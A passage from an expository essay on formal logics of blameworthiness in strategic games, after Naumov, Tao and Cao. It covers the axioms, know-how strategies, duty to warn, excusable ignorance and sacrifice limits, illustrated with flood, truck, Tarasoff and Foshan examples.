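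The axiom got its name because Naumov and Tao informally call φ a "cause" of ψ when φ implies ψ on every play. In this example that would make the flood a cause of the open gate, which is backwards. In 2022, Cao and Naumov gave the axiom a more fitting name, Strict Conditional.

A stranger result appears when the stronger statement has an irrelevant part. Suppose the outcomes in the gun case also include the weather, and it was raining when the girl died. "The girl died and it rained" implies "the girl died" on every play. The grandfather is blameable for her death, so by Blame for Cause he is also blameable for "the girl died and it rained". The same argument works with any other true statement in place of "it rained".

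One can even start without any harm. Let φ be anything that happened, and let p be the statement that an agent took the action they actually took. Suppose the agent had at least one other action available.

1. The statement p is true, and the agent's other action would have made it false on every play. So the agent is blameable for p.
2. The conjunction φ ∧ p implies p on every play.
3. Both φ and p are true, so φ ∧ p is true.
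4. By Blame for Cause, the agent is blameable for φ ∧ p.

Someone who drinks tea while an earthquake destroys a distant city, but could have had coffee instead, is therefore blameable for "an earthquake destroyed the city and I drank tea".

A more detailed description of the outcome produces a charge against the person who did nothing wrong as easily as against the person who let the water in. When only Ann opens her gate in the one-gate game, she is not individually blameable for the flood, which is the definition's hardest verdict to accept. She is blameable for "the valley flooded and Ann's gate was open", which sounds much like the reproach people would want to make. But Ben is equally blameable for "the valley flooded and Ben's gate was shut", because he could have made that statement false by opening his gate.

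A defender can point out that blame for a conjunction does not imply blame for each part, since the axioms do not let one derive B_C ψ from B_C(φ ∧ ψ). The grandfather could not have stopped the rain, so he is not blameable for it. B_C(φ ∧ ψ) means only that he could have prevented the combination, which is true. The English sentence "he is to blame for her death and the rain" sounds absurd because it suggests he is to blame for each. This answers the complaint about the weather, but it doesn't explain why a word for blame should apply to the tea drinker.

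B_C takes no account of good and bad. On the play (hide, alive), the grandfather is blameable for having hidden the gun, since he could have exposed it. Nobody would ordinarily call this blame, so B_C can express a moral charge only when φ is harmful. A defender can point this out, but "an earthquake destroyed the city and I drank tea" does describe a harm. The agent could not have prevented that harm, and the formal language cannot separate it from the tea-drinking.

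One could also restrict blame to statements about outcomes. This would block the argument about the tea unless the outcome contained a trace of the choice, such as an empty cup. But it would also rule out blaming the grandfather for leaving the gun exposed on a day when nobody was hurt. And it would still allow blame for "the girl died and it rained", because both parts describe the outcome.

The best answer is probably to fix a list of harms beforehand, such as the girl's death or the flood, and apply B_C only to statements on that list. This would exclude conjunctions with rain or tea. But choosing the statements would then be part of the moral judgement, and the logic provides no method for it.

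### Why blame does not pass to weaker statements

The converse of Blame for Cause would say that anyone blamable for φ is also blamable for everything φ implies. It is invalid, and the lifeguard example shows why it should be. "The first swimmer drowned" implies "at least one swimmer drowned", but the lifeguard could have prevented the first outcome and not the second. A weaker statement is true on more plays, so preventing it takes more power.

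The result is less intuitive in the one-gate game, where "Ann's gate is open" implies "the valley floods" on every play. Ann is blameable for opening her gate but not for the flood, because she cannot prevent the plays where only Ben's gate is open. Yet people often reason that because she is to blame for opening the gate, and an open gate floods the valley, she is to blame for the flood. Naumov and Tao's logic does not allow this inference from a deed to its results, although it does pass blame from a result to whatever suffices for it.

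Adding the missing inference as an axiom would not fix this. Every statement implies ⊤, so anyone blameable for anything would also be blameable for a tautology. If nobody can be blameable for a tautology, then nobody could be blameable for anything.

### Blame for being blameable

B_C φ is a statement about plays, so one can put a second operator in front of it. B_C B_C φ means that C is blameable for being blameable for φ. Naumov and Tao prove that this is equivalent to B_C φ. The implication from B_C B_C φ to B_C φ is an instance of Truth. The proof of the converse takes four steps.

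1. B_C φ → φ, by Truth.
2. N(B_C φ → φ), by Necessitation.
3. N(B_C φ → φ) → (B_C φ → (B_C φ → B_C B_C φ)), which is Blame for Cause with B_C φ in place of φ and φ in place of ψ.
4. B_C φ → B_C B_C φ, by Modus Ponens and propositional logic.

This is reasonable for a single person. If the grandfather had kept the gun locked up, he would have prevented the girl's death and avoided blame for it.

For two different coalitions C and D, the same axioms make B_D B_C φ equivalent to B_D φ ∧ B_C φ. Replacing the coalition in step 3 by D shows that if both are blameable for φ, then D is blameable for the fact that C is. Conversely, if D is blameable for B_C φ, then by Truth and Fairness φ and B_C φ are true on the same plays, so D could also have prevented φ. When both gates are open in the two-gate game, Ann is therefore blameable for the fact that Ben is blameable for the flood. She could have prevented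 him from being blameable by keeping her own gate shut, but it is odd to blame her for this as well. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* also discusses the meaning of such nested formulas, for games in which agents move in turn.

### Tautologies and the extra axiom

The eight axioms do not rule out blame for a tautology. Such blame can arise in the original framework when an agent can halt the system before it reaches an outcome. Naumov and Tao (2023) explain in *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games* that they later excluded such games because it is unclear whether ending a game should count as preventing an undesired event or as something worse, which they compare to the end of the world.

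The logic needs one more axiom for games in which every complete action profile has an outcome. Naumov and Tao's 2018 preprint gives it as ¬B_C ⊥, "nobody is blameable for a contradiction". This must be a slip, since that formula already follows from Truth, which has B_C ⊥ → ⊥ as an instance. The conference version has the correct formula, ¬B_C ⊤, which Cao and Naumov include in their 2022 system as Blamelessness of Truth.

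This axiom implies that nobody is blameable for anything necessary, such as the fact that 2 + 2 = 4. If φ is true on every play, then ⊤ implies φ on every play, so by Blame for Cause a coalition blameable for φ would also be blameable for ⊤, which the axiom rules out. Logics of seeing to it need a separate condition to get this result, because whatever an agent does guarantees that 2 + 2 = 4. The axiom also limits how power can be divided. If Ann alone could guarantee a dry valley and Ben alone could guarantee a flood, then by Joint Responsibility the two together could be blameable for "the valley floods or it doesn't". The axiom rules this out too, so Ann and Ben cannot both have these powers.

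### Soundness and completeness

A logical system is sound if every formula one can prove in it is true on every play of every game. To show this, Naumov and Tao check each axiom against the definition, as in the proof of Joint Responsibility, and the two rules preserve this property. A system is complete if every formula that is true on every play of every game can be proved in it. Completeness is harder to establish, and it makes the eight axioms a full account of the definition's general commitments. This account covers only what the language can express, which does not include knowledge, cost or the order of moves.

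The usual way to prove completeness is to show that any formula without a proof is false on some play of some game. Suppose that χ has no proof. Then ¬χ is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from it, and one can add formulas to it until any other would create a contradiction. The result is a maximal consistent set, ω₀, which contains either each formula or its negation. It amounts to a complete description of one possible play, including which statements are necessary and who is blameable for what. Naumov and Tao then construct a game that fits this description.

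- The outcomes are the maximal consistent sets that contain every φ for which N φ is in ω₀. One of them is ω₀ itself.
- The actions are formulas. An agent who chooses the action ψ votes to veto ψ.
- A veto of ψ succeeds if every member of a coalition C votes for it and N̄ B_C ψ is in ω₀, so that C is blameable for ψ on some play according to the description. The outcome must then contain ¬ψ. Every pair of votes and an outcome that respects all successful vetoes is a play.

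If ω₀ describes the one-gate game, for example, Ann's vote alone cannot veto the flood, but she and Ben can veto it together.

The remaining step is to show that a formula is true on a play exactly when it belongs to the play's outcome. This will imply that χ is false on a play whose outcome is ω₀, as required. The proof goes from simpler to more complex formulas, and the important case is B_C ψ.

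Suppose first that B_C ψ belongs to the outcome. By Truth, ψ belongs to it too, so ψ is true on the play. The members of C also had a strategy to prevent ψ, since a veto would have succeeded if they had all voted for it. B_C ψ is therefore true.

Now suppose that B_C ψ does not belong to the outcome. If ψ does not belong to it either, ψ is false and nobody is blameable for it. If ψ does belong to it, one has to show that C could not have prevented ψ, which means that ψ might still have been true however the members of C had voted. Let everyone outside C abstain by voting to veto ⊥, which is false anyway. The members of C may succeed in vetoing some formulas χ₁, …, χₙ, each through a smaller group D₁, …, Dₙ within C. No two of these groups share a member, because each agent has only one vote.

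If those vetoes ruled out ψ, ψ would imply χ₁ ∨ … ∨ χₙ on every play. By Joint Responsibility, the groups D₁, …, Dₙ together would be blameable for that disjunction whenever it was true. By Monotonicity, C would be blameable for it too. By Blame for Cause, C would then be blameable for ψ whenever ψ was true. B_C ψ would therefore belong to the outcome, which contradicts the assumption. So C had no strategy to prevent ψ.

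The proof also needs the remaining axioms. It uses Fairness when there is a single veto, and without None to Blame the empty coalition could veto a statement with no votes. Cao and Naumov's later proof still uses voting, but each vote also includes a coalition and a cost.

### What the minimality condition changes

The minimality condition requires that no smaller group within the blamed coalition could have prevented the outcome. It replaces Monotonicity with nearly its opposite, the axiom Minimality in Cao and Naumov's 2022 system: B_C φ → ¬B_D φ, where D is a proper subset of C. (They use the name Monotonicity for an axiom about costs.) Truth, None to Blame and Fairness remain unchanged because the new condition, like the old one, does not depend on the actual play.

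Joint Responsibility now has a weaker conclusion, that C ∪ D or some subset of it is blameable for φ ∨ ψ. In the two-gate game, let φ and ψ both be "the valley floods". Ann is blameable for φ and Ben for ψ, but the pair is not blameable for φ ∨ ψ.

Blame for Cause becomes weaker in the same way. If C is blameable for ψ, φ is true, and φ implies ψ on every play, then C or some subset of C is blameable for φ. Naumov and Tao explain that C's strategy for preventing ψ also prevents φ, but C may no longer be a minimal coalition that could have prevented φ. When both gates are open in the one-gate game, for instance, the pair is blameable for the flood. But either agent alone could have made the stronger statement "both gates are open" false, so Ann and Ben are each blameable for it, and the pair is not.

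The 2022 system has a further axiom, Substitution: N(φ ↔ ψ) → (B_C φ → B_C ψ). It means that if two statements are true on exactly the same plays, whoever is blameable for one is blameable for the other. In the original system, this follows directly from Blame for Cause. Cao and Naumov list it separately, but it still follows from their other axioms. Suppose C is blameable for φ. The weakened Blame for Cause gives a subset D of C that is blameable for ψ, and a second application gives a subset E of D that is blameable for φ. By Minimality, E cannot be smaller than C, so D must be C itself.

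The minimality condition does not solve the conjunction problem for individuals, since it never changes a verdict about a single agent. The grandfather is still blameable for "the girl died and it rained", and the tea drinker is still blameable for the conjunction of the earthquake and the tea. For groups, the condition can shift the blame. When only Ann opens her gate in the one-gate game, the pair is blameable for the flood, but Ann alone is blameable for "the valley flooded and Ann's gate was open", and Ben alone is blameable for "the valley flooded and Ben's gate was shut".

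## Knowing how to prevent the outcome

A driver and a self-driving truck are approaching the same intersection. The truck should give way, but its brakes have just failed and it cannot slow down. It flashes its lights and broadcasts its exact speed by radio. The driver sees the lights but does not receive the radio signal. She can speed up to cross ahead of the truck or slow down to let it pass. Only one of these will avoid a crash, and which one depends on the truck's speed, which she does not know. She slows down, and they collide.

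In an example from Naumov and Tao, a driver could have avoided a crash by accelerating. If blame required only the power to prevent the outcome, she would be blameable. Naumov and Tao doubt that a court would hold her responsible, so their 2020 definition also requires that a blameable coalition knew how to prevent the outcome.

### One strategy for every state

A game has a set I of initial states. In the truck game, these are "high" and "low", the truck's two possible speeds. Each agent a has an indistinguishability relation ~_a, where α ~_a α′ means that a cannot tell, before acting, whether the game starts in α or α′. For a coalition C, α ~_C α′ means that no member of C can tell α from α′. A play is written (α, δ, ω), where α is its initial state.

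(α, δ, ω) ⊩ B_C φ if and only if

1. (α, δ, ω) ⊩ φ,
2. there is an action profile s of C such that, for every play (α′, δ′, ω′) in P, if α ~_C α′ and s =_C δ′, then φ is false on (α′, δ′, ω′), and
3. for every proper subset D of C and every action profile s of D, there is a play (α′, δ′, ω′) in P such that α ~_D α′, s =_D δ′ and φ is true on (α′, δ′, ω′).

Condition 3 is the minimality condition, adjusted for knowledge. The profile s in condition 2 is a know-how strategy, a single strategy that works in every state C cannot tell apart from the actual one.

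The order of the quantifiers matters. A strategy s prevents φ from α if φ is false on every play that starts in α and in which the coalition C follows s. Three requirements on a coalition are then possible.

| Requirement | Formal condition |
|---|---|
| C had a strategy | There is an s that prevents φ from α. |
| C knew that it had a strategy | For every α′ with α ~_C α′, there is an s that prevents φ from α′. |
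| C knew a strategy | There is an s that, for every α′ with α ~_C α′, prevents φ from α′. |

Each requirement is stronger than the one above it. The second, knowing that one has a strategy, allows s to vary with the state, while the third, knowing what the strategy is, requires the same s to work in all the states the agent cannot tell apart. The driver meets the first two requirements, since she knows that one of her two options will work, but fails the third because she doesn't know which one. In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, an earlier version of the theory without the minimality condition, Naumov and Tao (2018) acknowledge that other logicians had already drawn this distinction. Some of those logicians call strategies of the third kind "uniform" or "executable".

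The truck game has one agent and four plays. Naumov and Tao compare the driver with a self-driving car that knows the truck's speed from its signal.

| Play | Blameable for the collision if the agent knows the speed | Blameable if the agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| (high, speed up, collision) | yes | no |
| (high, slow down, no collision) | no | no |
| (low, speed up, no collision) | no | no |
| (low, slow down, collision) | yes | no |

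An agent who knows the truck's speed can tell the two states apart, so condition 2 covers only plays from the actual state, and in each state one of the two actions is safe. For the driver, who doesn't know the speed, condition 2 covers plays from both states. Speeding up fails if the truck is fast and slowing down fails if it is slow, so she has no know-how strategy and is not blameable on any play.

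This excuse depends on how one describes the accident. Let φ be "the vehicles collided and the driver slowed down". If she had sped up, φ would have been false whichever speed the truck was going, and she knew that. She is therefore blameable for φ, although not for the collision. Irrelevant additions like this already caused problems for the definition without knowledge, and here they defeat the requirement that she know how to prevent the outcome, which was meant to excuse her.

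### Knowledge that nobody pooled

A coalition can tell two states apart if at least one of its members can. Its knowledge is therefore distributed knowledge, roughly what the members would know if they pooled their information. The formula K_C φ means that C distributively knew, before anyone acted, that φ would be true. Formally, φ is true on every play (α′, δ′, ω′) with α ~_C α′. The empty coalition cannot tell any states apart, so K_∅ φ is the same as N φ.

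Naumov and Tao illustrate distributed knowledge with four vehicles at a crossing. The light has just turned yellow for car a and truck t, and it is red for cars b and c. Normally a and t would drive through, the light would change, and b and c would follow. But the brakes of c fail, and t is too close to the crossing to stop. The two can still avoid each other if c accelerates and passes first while t slows down. However, c needs to know the speed of a to avoid going so fast that it hits a, and t needs to know the speed of b to avoid going so slowly that it collides with b. Buildings block their views, so c can measure only the speed of b, and t can measure only the speed of a.

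Each of c and t has the number that the other needs. Neither knows how to prevent a collision alone, but together they do, so if a collision happens, they are blameable as a pair. The coalition of all four vehicles also satisfies condition 2, but it is not minimal.

It seems fair to blame c and t for not exchanging their measurements, since both are self-driving and can talk by radio. But the definition does not mention the radio, and the pair would be just as blameable if it were broken. The same issue arises in the first example, where the driver is the only agent in Naumov and Tao's model, if one adds the truck as a second agent that knows its own speed but cannot affect the collision. The truck and the driver then have a know-how strategy together and neither has one alone, so the pair is blameable for the crash, even though the driver's problem was that the truck's signal did not reach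 her.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, take more account of such obstacles. They imagine a hundred fishermen who destroy the fish stock of a lake, and argue that the group deserves much less blame if its members have no common language than if they could easily have coordinated. They also doubt that a group has an epistemic state, and suggest using the beliefs of one agent or those that society thinks a reasonable agent would have. For distributed knowledge, a natural test would be whether the members could have shared what they knew in time to prevent the outcome. One could build this test into a game by making communication an earlier move. Without such a test, blaming the pair means only that the group contained both the necessary information and the necessary power.

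### Responsibility and regret

Naumov and Tao call a coalition responsible, but not blameable, if it could have prevented the outcome but did not know how. They define responsibility by replacing every α′ in conditions 2 and 3 with the actual initial state α, so the coalition's knowledge no longer matters. The driver who slows down in front of the slow truck is responsible for the collision in this sense.

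A single agent who is blameable for something is also responsible for it. This is not true of groups, because the minimality condition can select different coalitions for blame and for responsibility. If the truck counts as an agent, the driver alone is responsible for the collision, since she alone had the power to prevent it, but she is not blameable. The truck and the driver are blameable as a pair but not responsible as a pair, because the driver did not need the truck's help to prevent the collision. For groups, then, knowledge is not simply an extra requirement on top of responsibility, although that would be more natural.

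Both blame and responsibility concern the situation before the agents act. Regret depends on what they find out later. To define it, Naumov and Tao add a relation ω ≈_C ω′, which means that C cannot tell the outcomes ω and ω′ apart. An initial state is compatible with what C has learned if some play from that state ends in an outcome that C cannot tell apart from the actual one. C regrets φ if

- C knows afterwards that φ is true, and
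- there is one action profile of C that would have prevented φ from every compatible initial state.

They contrast this with a weaker version, which they attribute to Lorini and Schwarzentruber, in which C only has to learn that it had some strategy, and that strategy may differ between compatible states.

The driver regrets the collision only in the weaker sense, though hers should be a clear case of regret. The truck game has just two outcomes, "collision" and "no collision". A collision is compatible with either truck speed, since a fast truck would have hit her if she had sped up. The relation ≈_C compares only outcomes, so it doesn't capture that she remembers slowing down and can work out that the truck was slow. A modeller can correct this by treating collisions with a fast truck and with a slow truck as different outcomes. The driver then learns that she should have accelerated, and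 regrets the collision in the stronger sense too.

She still isn't blameable, because learning afterwards how one could have prevented something isn't grounds for blame. Blame also doesn't require knowing that the harm occurred. Naumov and Tao point out that a murderer is to blame for a death even without knowing that the victim died.

### The axioms for knowledge and blame

Let K̄_C φ stand for ¬K_C ¬φ, meaning that C could not rule out φ before acting. The two main axioms of the 2020 system are as follows.

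- **Joint Blameworthiness:** if K̄_C B_C φ and K̄_D B_D ψ are true, φ ∨ ψ is true, and C and D have no member in common, then B_E(φ ∨ ψ) is true for some E ⊆ C ∪ D.
- **Knowledge and Blameworthiness:** if K_C(φ → ψ), K̄_D B_D ψ and φ are true, then B_E φ is true for some E ⊆ C ∪ D.

Joint Blameworthiness replaces the axiom about combining two groups. The old axiom required only that each group be blameable on some play of the game, which is no longer enough. Suppose the driver's radio works only on some days, and she always knows whether it is working. She is blameable for a collision on days when it works, but this gives her no know-how strategy on the other days. The new axiom therefore requires that each group, given what it knew in the actual state, could not rule out being blameable.

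The proof combines the two groups' strategies as before, but it must also show that each group knew its strategy in the actual state α. Since C could not exclude being blameable for φ, some play from a state α₁ with α ~_C α₁ makes C blameable for φ. C therefore has a profile that prevents φ from every state it cannot tell apart from α₁. Because ~_C is an equivalence relation, these are also the states C cannot tell apart from α, so the profile is a know-how strategy in α too. The same argument applies to D and ψ. Together, C and D know at least as much as each does alone, so their combined profile is a know-how strategy to prevent φ ∨ ψ, and a minimal coalition E within C ∪ D is blameable for φ ∨ ψ.

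Knowledge and Blameworthiness allows one group to know about a connection and another to know how to act. Suppose a town's drinking water becomes contaminated because an operator left a valve open. A chemist knows from that morning's tests that contamination can get in only through the valve, and so knows that φ ("the drinking water is contaminated") implies ψ ("the valve is open"). The operator is blameable for ψ but cannot rule out that the water is already contaminated, in which case closing the valve would not help. By the axiom, some coalition of the two is blameable for φ. That coalition must be the pair, because the operator did not know that closing the valve would work and the chemist had no control over it.

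Under the axiom Fairness, a coalition that is blameable for φ on one play is blameable for it on every play where φ is true. This axiom also fails when the driver's radio works only on some days. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* replaces it with Knowledge of Fairness, B_C φ → K_C(φ → B_C φ), which means that a coalition blameable for φ knew beforehand that it would be blameable if φ happened. The coalition need not have expected φ or thought it likely.

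### When somebody else knew

The chemist has no control over the valve, so including the chemist in a blameable pair is reasonable only if the chemist should have told the operator about the tests. Naumov and Tao (2019) study this situation in *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*. Their example is Prosenjit Poddar's murder of Tatiana Tarasoff in California in October 1969. Poddar was a graduate student in whom Tarasoff had lost interest. Less than two months before the murder, he told his psychiatrist at a university clinic that he intended to buy a gun and kill her. The psychiatrist informed the campus police.

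In Naumov and Tao's model, the danger peaks in either October or November, and Tarasoff's parents can take her away in one of those months. She dies if Poddar attacks while she is at home. Like the driver, her parents have two options, only one of which will work, and they do not know which. The university knows when the danger will peak. The formula B_C^D φ means that φ is true and C knew how D could have prevented it.

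(α, δ, ω) ⊩ B_C^D φ if and only if

1. (α, δ, ω) ⊩ φ, and
2. there is an action profile s of D such that, for every play (α′, δ′, ω′) in P, if α ~_C α′ and s =_D δ′, then φ is false on (α′, δ′, ω′).

Coalition C knows how coalition D could have prevented the outcome. If C and D are the same coalition, the formula expresses ordinary blame without the minimality condition. In the Tarasoff case, the formula is true when C is the university and D is the parents, but the parents are not blameable themselves.

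However, the formula is too broad as a definition of failing to warn. Tarasoff would have survived in either month if Poddar had not attacked, and knowing this takes no special information. So everyone, including the empty coalition, "knew how Poddar could have prevented" her death, and the formula is true of any bystander when D is Poddar. A warning is useful only if the people who could act lack the knowledge, so the definition could also require that D did not know how to prevent φ. The game also doesn't model whether the university was able to warn anyone.

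Naumov and Tao do not choose a minimality condition for this operator, because there are several ways to state one. Two of the four they list give different results for the university. One requires C to be a smallest coalition that knew how D could have prevented the outcome. Under this condition, the university still counts as having failed to warn the parents, but no longer counts as having failed to warn Poddar. The other requires C to be a smallest coalition that knew how anybody could have prevented the outcome. Under this condition, the university no longer counts as having failed to warn anyone, since even the empty coalition knew what Poddar could have done. The first condition suits the case better.

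The parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient. The duty applies if a therapist determines that the patient is dangerous or, by the standards of the profession, "should determine" it, whereas B_C^D requires actual knowledge.

### Not knowing of any danger

Philosophers usually hold that moral responsibility requires both control over one's action and a suitable state of mind. The second requirement is called the epistemic condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a blameworthy person might have to be aware of: the action itself, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. Suppose John presses a button he thinks is a light switch, but it starts a treadmill Mary is standing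 on, and she breaks her arm. Unless he is to blame for not knowing what the button did, he does not seem to be to blame for her injury.

Naumov and Tao's requirement concerns only alternatives, and John still counts as blameable under it. He knew that leaving the button alone would not start anything, so he had a know-how strategy to prevent Mary's fall. A case from the philosopher Rik Peels, which Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025) discuss in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, shows the same problem. A father gives his daughter a piece of chocolate that, unknown to him, a maniac has poisoned. He has no reason to suspect anything, and Peels considers him entirely blameless. In a game with the initial states "poisoned" and "clean" and the actions "give" and "keep", keeping the chocolate prevents her from being poisoned in both states, so the father is blameable if she is poisoned.

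Peels distinguishes ignorance of one's obligation, of one's ability to meet it, of how to meet it, and of what one's action will lead to. The driver does not know how to avoid the harm, and the know-how requirement excuses people like her. The father does not know what his action will lead to, and the requirement does not excuse him. A second father has heard that someone is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, notices that the bar is open, and gives it to his daughter anyway. Peels holds him partly to blame, but the game cannot distinguish him from the first father, because neither father in the game can tell "poisoned" from "clean".

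Kubyshkina and colleagues offer a logic that can separate the two. Its operator I expresses excusable ignorance, so I φ means that an agent is excusably ignorant of φ. I φ is true in a world w if φ is true in w and not true in any other world the agent considers possible. Worlds can be incomplete, leaving φ neither true nor false, which represents an agent who has never thought about φ. Only the second father considers it possible that the chocolate is poisoned. The logic has no actions or strategies, so a theory of blame would need to combine it with a game.

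The opposite difficulty, of excusing people who lack strict knowledge, turns out to be less serious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* notes that many philosophers think true belief is enough for the epistemic condition. In an example from Gideon Rosen, Dorfman puts arsenic in his wife's tea. He bought it from a notorious liar who usually sells sugar to would-be poisoners, so he believes but does not know that it is arsenic. He is plainly to blame. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, he is blameable because he knew how to leave her tea alone, but the innocent father is blameable for the same reason.

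The US *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal law, distinguishes four culpable states of mind. People act purposely if they consciously aim to cause the result, and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligently if they should be aware of such a risk. Naumov and Tao cite the Code to support excusing the driver, whose case they classify as strict liability, a guilty act without a guilty mind. However, the Code's categories concern awareness of the harm or its risk, not knowledge of how to prevent it, and the two criteria can lead to quite different results.

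| Person | State of mind under the Code | Blameable under the 2020 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who slows down, trying to avoid the truck | probably none of the four | no |
| Driver who slows down, hoping to hit the truck | purpose | no |
| Father with no reason to suspect poison | none of the four | yes |
| Father who has heard the news and seen the open bar | recklessness | yes |
| Father who knows that the chocolate is poisoned | knowledge | yes |

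The second row is as serious a problem as the third. A driver who wants a crash but does not know which action will cause one also does not know which will prevent one, so she is not blameable if the crash happens. Naumov and Tao define a separate notion of being blameable for intentionally achieving φ. It requires that the agent's action guaranteed φ in every state the agent could not exclude, and that φ might have been false in one of those states. This is closer to acting knowingly than to acting on purpose, and it does not cover this driver either, since slowing down would have prevented the crash if the truck had been fast.

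### Culpable ignorance

Suppose that the driver does not know the truck's speed because she is drunk, and that she could easily have judged it if she were sober. Like the original driver, she has no know-how strategy and so is not blameable under the definition, although most people would blame her more for the crash because she was drunk. A drunk driver may even be convinced that driving is perfectly safe, as in a case that Friedenberg and Halpern discuss. Naumov and Tao's games cannot represent this belief, because an agent can never exclude the actual state and therefore has no false beliefs.

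One reply is to judge people by what they ought to have believed. Friedenberg and Halpern recommend this for the drunk driver, whose belief they regard as unacceptable. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) applies the same idea to a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor did not know the patient had high blood pressure, but a lawyer could argue that the side effect is well documented, so the doctor should have known of it and checked. The paper leaves open which beliefs to use in its definition of blame, but suggests that the agent's actual beliefs matter for intent, while the beliefs the agent should have had may matter more for liability.

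In the truck game, this reply amounts to replacing the drunk driver's relation ~_a with that of a sober driver, who can tell "high" from "low". She is then blameable on both collision plays. But nothing in the game determines what an agent ought to know. Philosophers who defend this approach usually require that the person both should and could have known. One of their examples is Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A dispute there keeps her for several hours, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. She bears the dog no ill will, and leaving it for a few minutes was not wrong, but many people still think she is to blame because she should and could have remembered.

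The other reply traces blame to an earlier choice. The drunk driver was sober when she started drinking, and she knew then that she could avoid a crash by not drinking or by leaving the car behind. The philosopher Holly Smith calls a choice that leaves a person ignorant later a "benighting act". In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao define responsibility in a way that allows for such tracing. They hold an agent "epistemically responsible" for an outcome if, at some decision point on the way to it, the agent knew how to prevent it. In one of their examples, Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob draws one without knowing which is which. Bob could have drawn the other straw, but he is not responsible for the result because he did not know how to get the one he wanted. In their account, agents who become confused or forget things still count as knowing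 how to prevent an outcome if everything they might do while confused leads to a point from which they know how to prevent it.

If the game starts at the bar, the drunk driver is responsible for the crash under the definition. But if it starts at breakfast, the sober driver who met the truck by bad luck is responsible too, because she knew she could avoid every collision by staying at home. Unlike her, the drunk driver could foresee the danger she was creating, but the definition does not require foresight. Tracing therefore repeats the mistake about the father and the chocolate, and it makes the verdict depend on where the modeller starts the game.

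Adding a requirement of awareness creates the opposite problem. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance. That requires an earlier act that led to the ignorance, and they are to blame for that act only if they knew at the time that it was wrong. If they did not, their blame depends on a still earlier act, and so on. They are therefore to blame only if they knowingly did wrong at some point in this chain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may happen so rarely that most ordinary blame for ignorant wrongdoing would be unjustified. Most philosophers reject this conclusion, but they disagree about which step of the argument is mistaken.

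American criminal law combines the two replies, as Yaffe explains in *Intoxication, Recklessness, and Negligence*. A passenger who gets drunk on a flight may take someone else's suitcase, unaware of the risk that it is not his. Courts typically treat him as reckless if a sober reasonable person would have been aware of the risk. They do so only if he chose to get drunk, and not if a flight attendant had secretly been putting vodka in his soda water. Maine's criminal code has a rule of this kind. If recklessness is an element of the offence, the Maine Legislature's *§37. Intoxication* makes it "immaterial" that self-induced intoxication left a person unaware of a risk. Yaffe defends the general approach under certain conditions, but he finds it puzzling that it should matter how the person came to be drunk if drunken obliviousness is as bad as recklessness.

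## The cost of prevention, degrees of blame and shares of it

The definitions above ignore how much a person would have had to sacrifice to prevent an outcome. They treat someone who could have saved a stranger only by dying in the attempt like someone who could have done it with a phone call. Both had the power to prevent the death and may have known how, but hardly anyone would blame the first person for holding back.

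In *The Limits of Morality* (1991), the philosopher Shelly Kagan attributes the thought behind this excuse to a "moderate", who thinks that nobody should have to give up more than a certain amount of their freedom to shape their own life, so that "morality can exact so much, and no more". Kagan argues against the moderate. Cao and Naumov borrow his book's title but build the moderate's limit into their definition of blame.

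### A limit on sacrifice

In Cao and Naumov's games, every action d has a cost ‖d‖, which is zero or more. The cost of an action profile to a coalition is the sum of its members' costs. The formula B_C^s φ means that coalition C is blameable for φ at sacrifice limit s. It is true on a play if

1. φ is true on that play,
2. C has an action profile γ with ‖γ‖ ≤ s such that φ is false on every play where C follows γ, and
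3. no proper subset of C has such a profile.

Condition 3 is the minimality condition restricted to strategies that cost at most s, so a coalition can be minimal for one value of s but not for another.

In the fire game, for example, Alice's actions a₁, a₂ and a₃ cost 100, 5 and 0, and Bob's actions b₁, b₂ and b₃ cost 10, 3 and 0. The fire started when Alice chose a₂ and Bob chose b₃. Alice could have prevented it alone with a₁, at a cost of 100, and the pair could have prevented it with a₂ and b₂, at a total cost of 5 + 3 = 8. Bob could not have prevented it alone.

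| Sacrifice limit | Blameable for the fire | Blameable without condition 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Alice and Bob together | Alice and Bob together |
| 50 | Alice and Bob together | Alice and Bob together |
| 100 | Alice | Alice; Alice and Bob together |

Raising the limit from 8 to 100 moves the blame from the pair to Alice. This is hard to accept, because Alice had already done her part of the low-cost plan by choosing a₂, and the fire started because Bob saved himself a cost of 3. A moral standard that requires larger sacrifices should require at least as much of Bob as before, yet at a limit of 100 he no longer belongs to any blameable coalition. The minimality condition causes the problem. Cao and Naumov's 2019 version does not include it, and there the pair stays blameable at every limit from 8 upwards.

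The axioms change little. In Joint Responsibility, the cost limits are added. If C is blameable for φ at limit s on some play, and a separate coalition D for ψ at limit t, then C and D together, or some part of them, are blameable for "φ or ψ" at limit s + t whenever that disjunction is true. Under a new axiom, which Cao and Naumov call Monotonicity, if C is blameable at limit s, then C or a part of it is blameable at any higher limit, as happens with Alice.

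The 2019 version applies the idea to a real case from October 2011, when a van ran over a two-year-old girl in Foshan, China. Eighteen people passed the girl, known in the Chinese media as Little Yueyue, before someone stopped to help, and she later died in hospital. Cao and Naumov reduce the passers-by to three and suppose that helping means paying 1,000 yuan towards her medical bill. Either of the first two could have saved her, but the third came too late. If all three walk on, each of the first two is individually blameable for her death at a limit of 1,000 yuan but not at 999.

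Some Chinese commentators excused the real passers-by in Foshan because of the possible cost of helping. In an earlier case in Nanjing, a court had ordered a young man who took an injured woman to hospital to pay 40 per cent of her medical costs. The passers-by may therefore have feared that helping would risk a large bill, whereas an action in these games has a single, certain cost.

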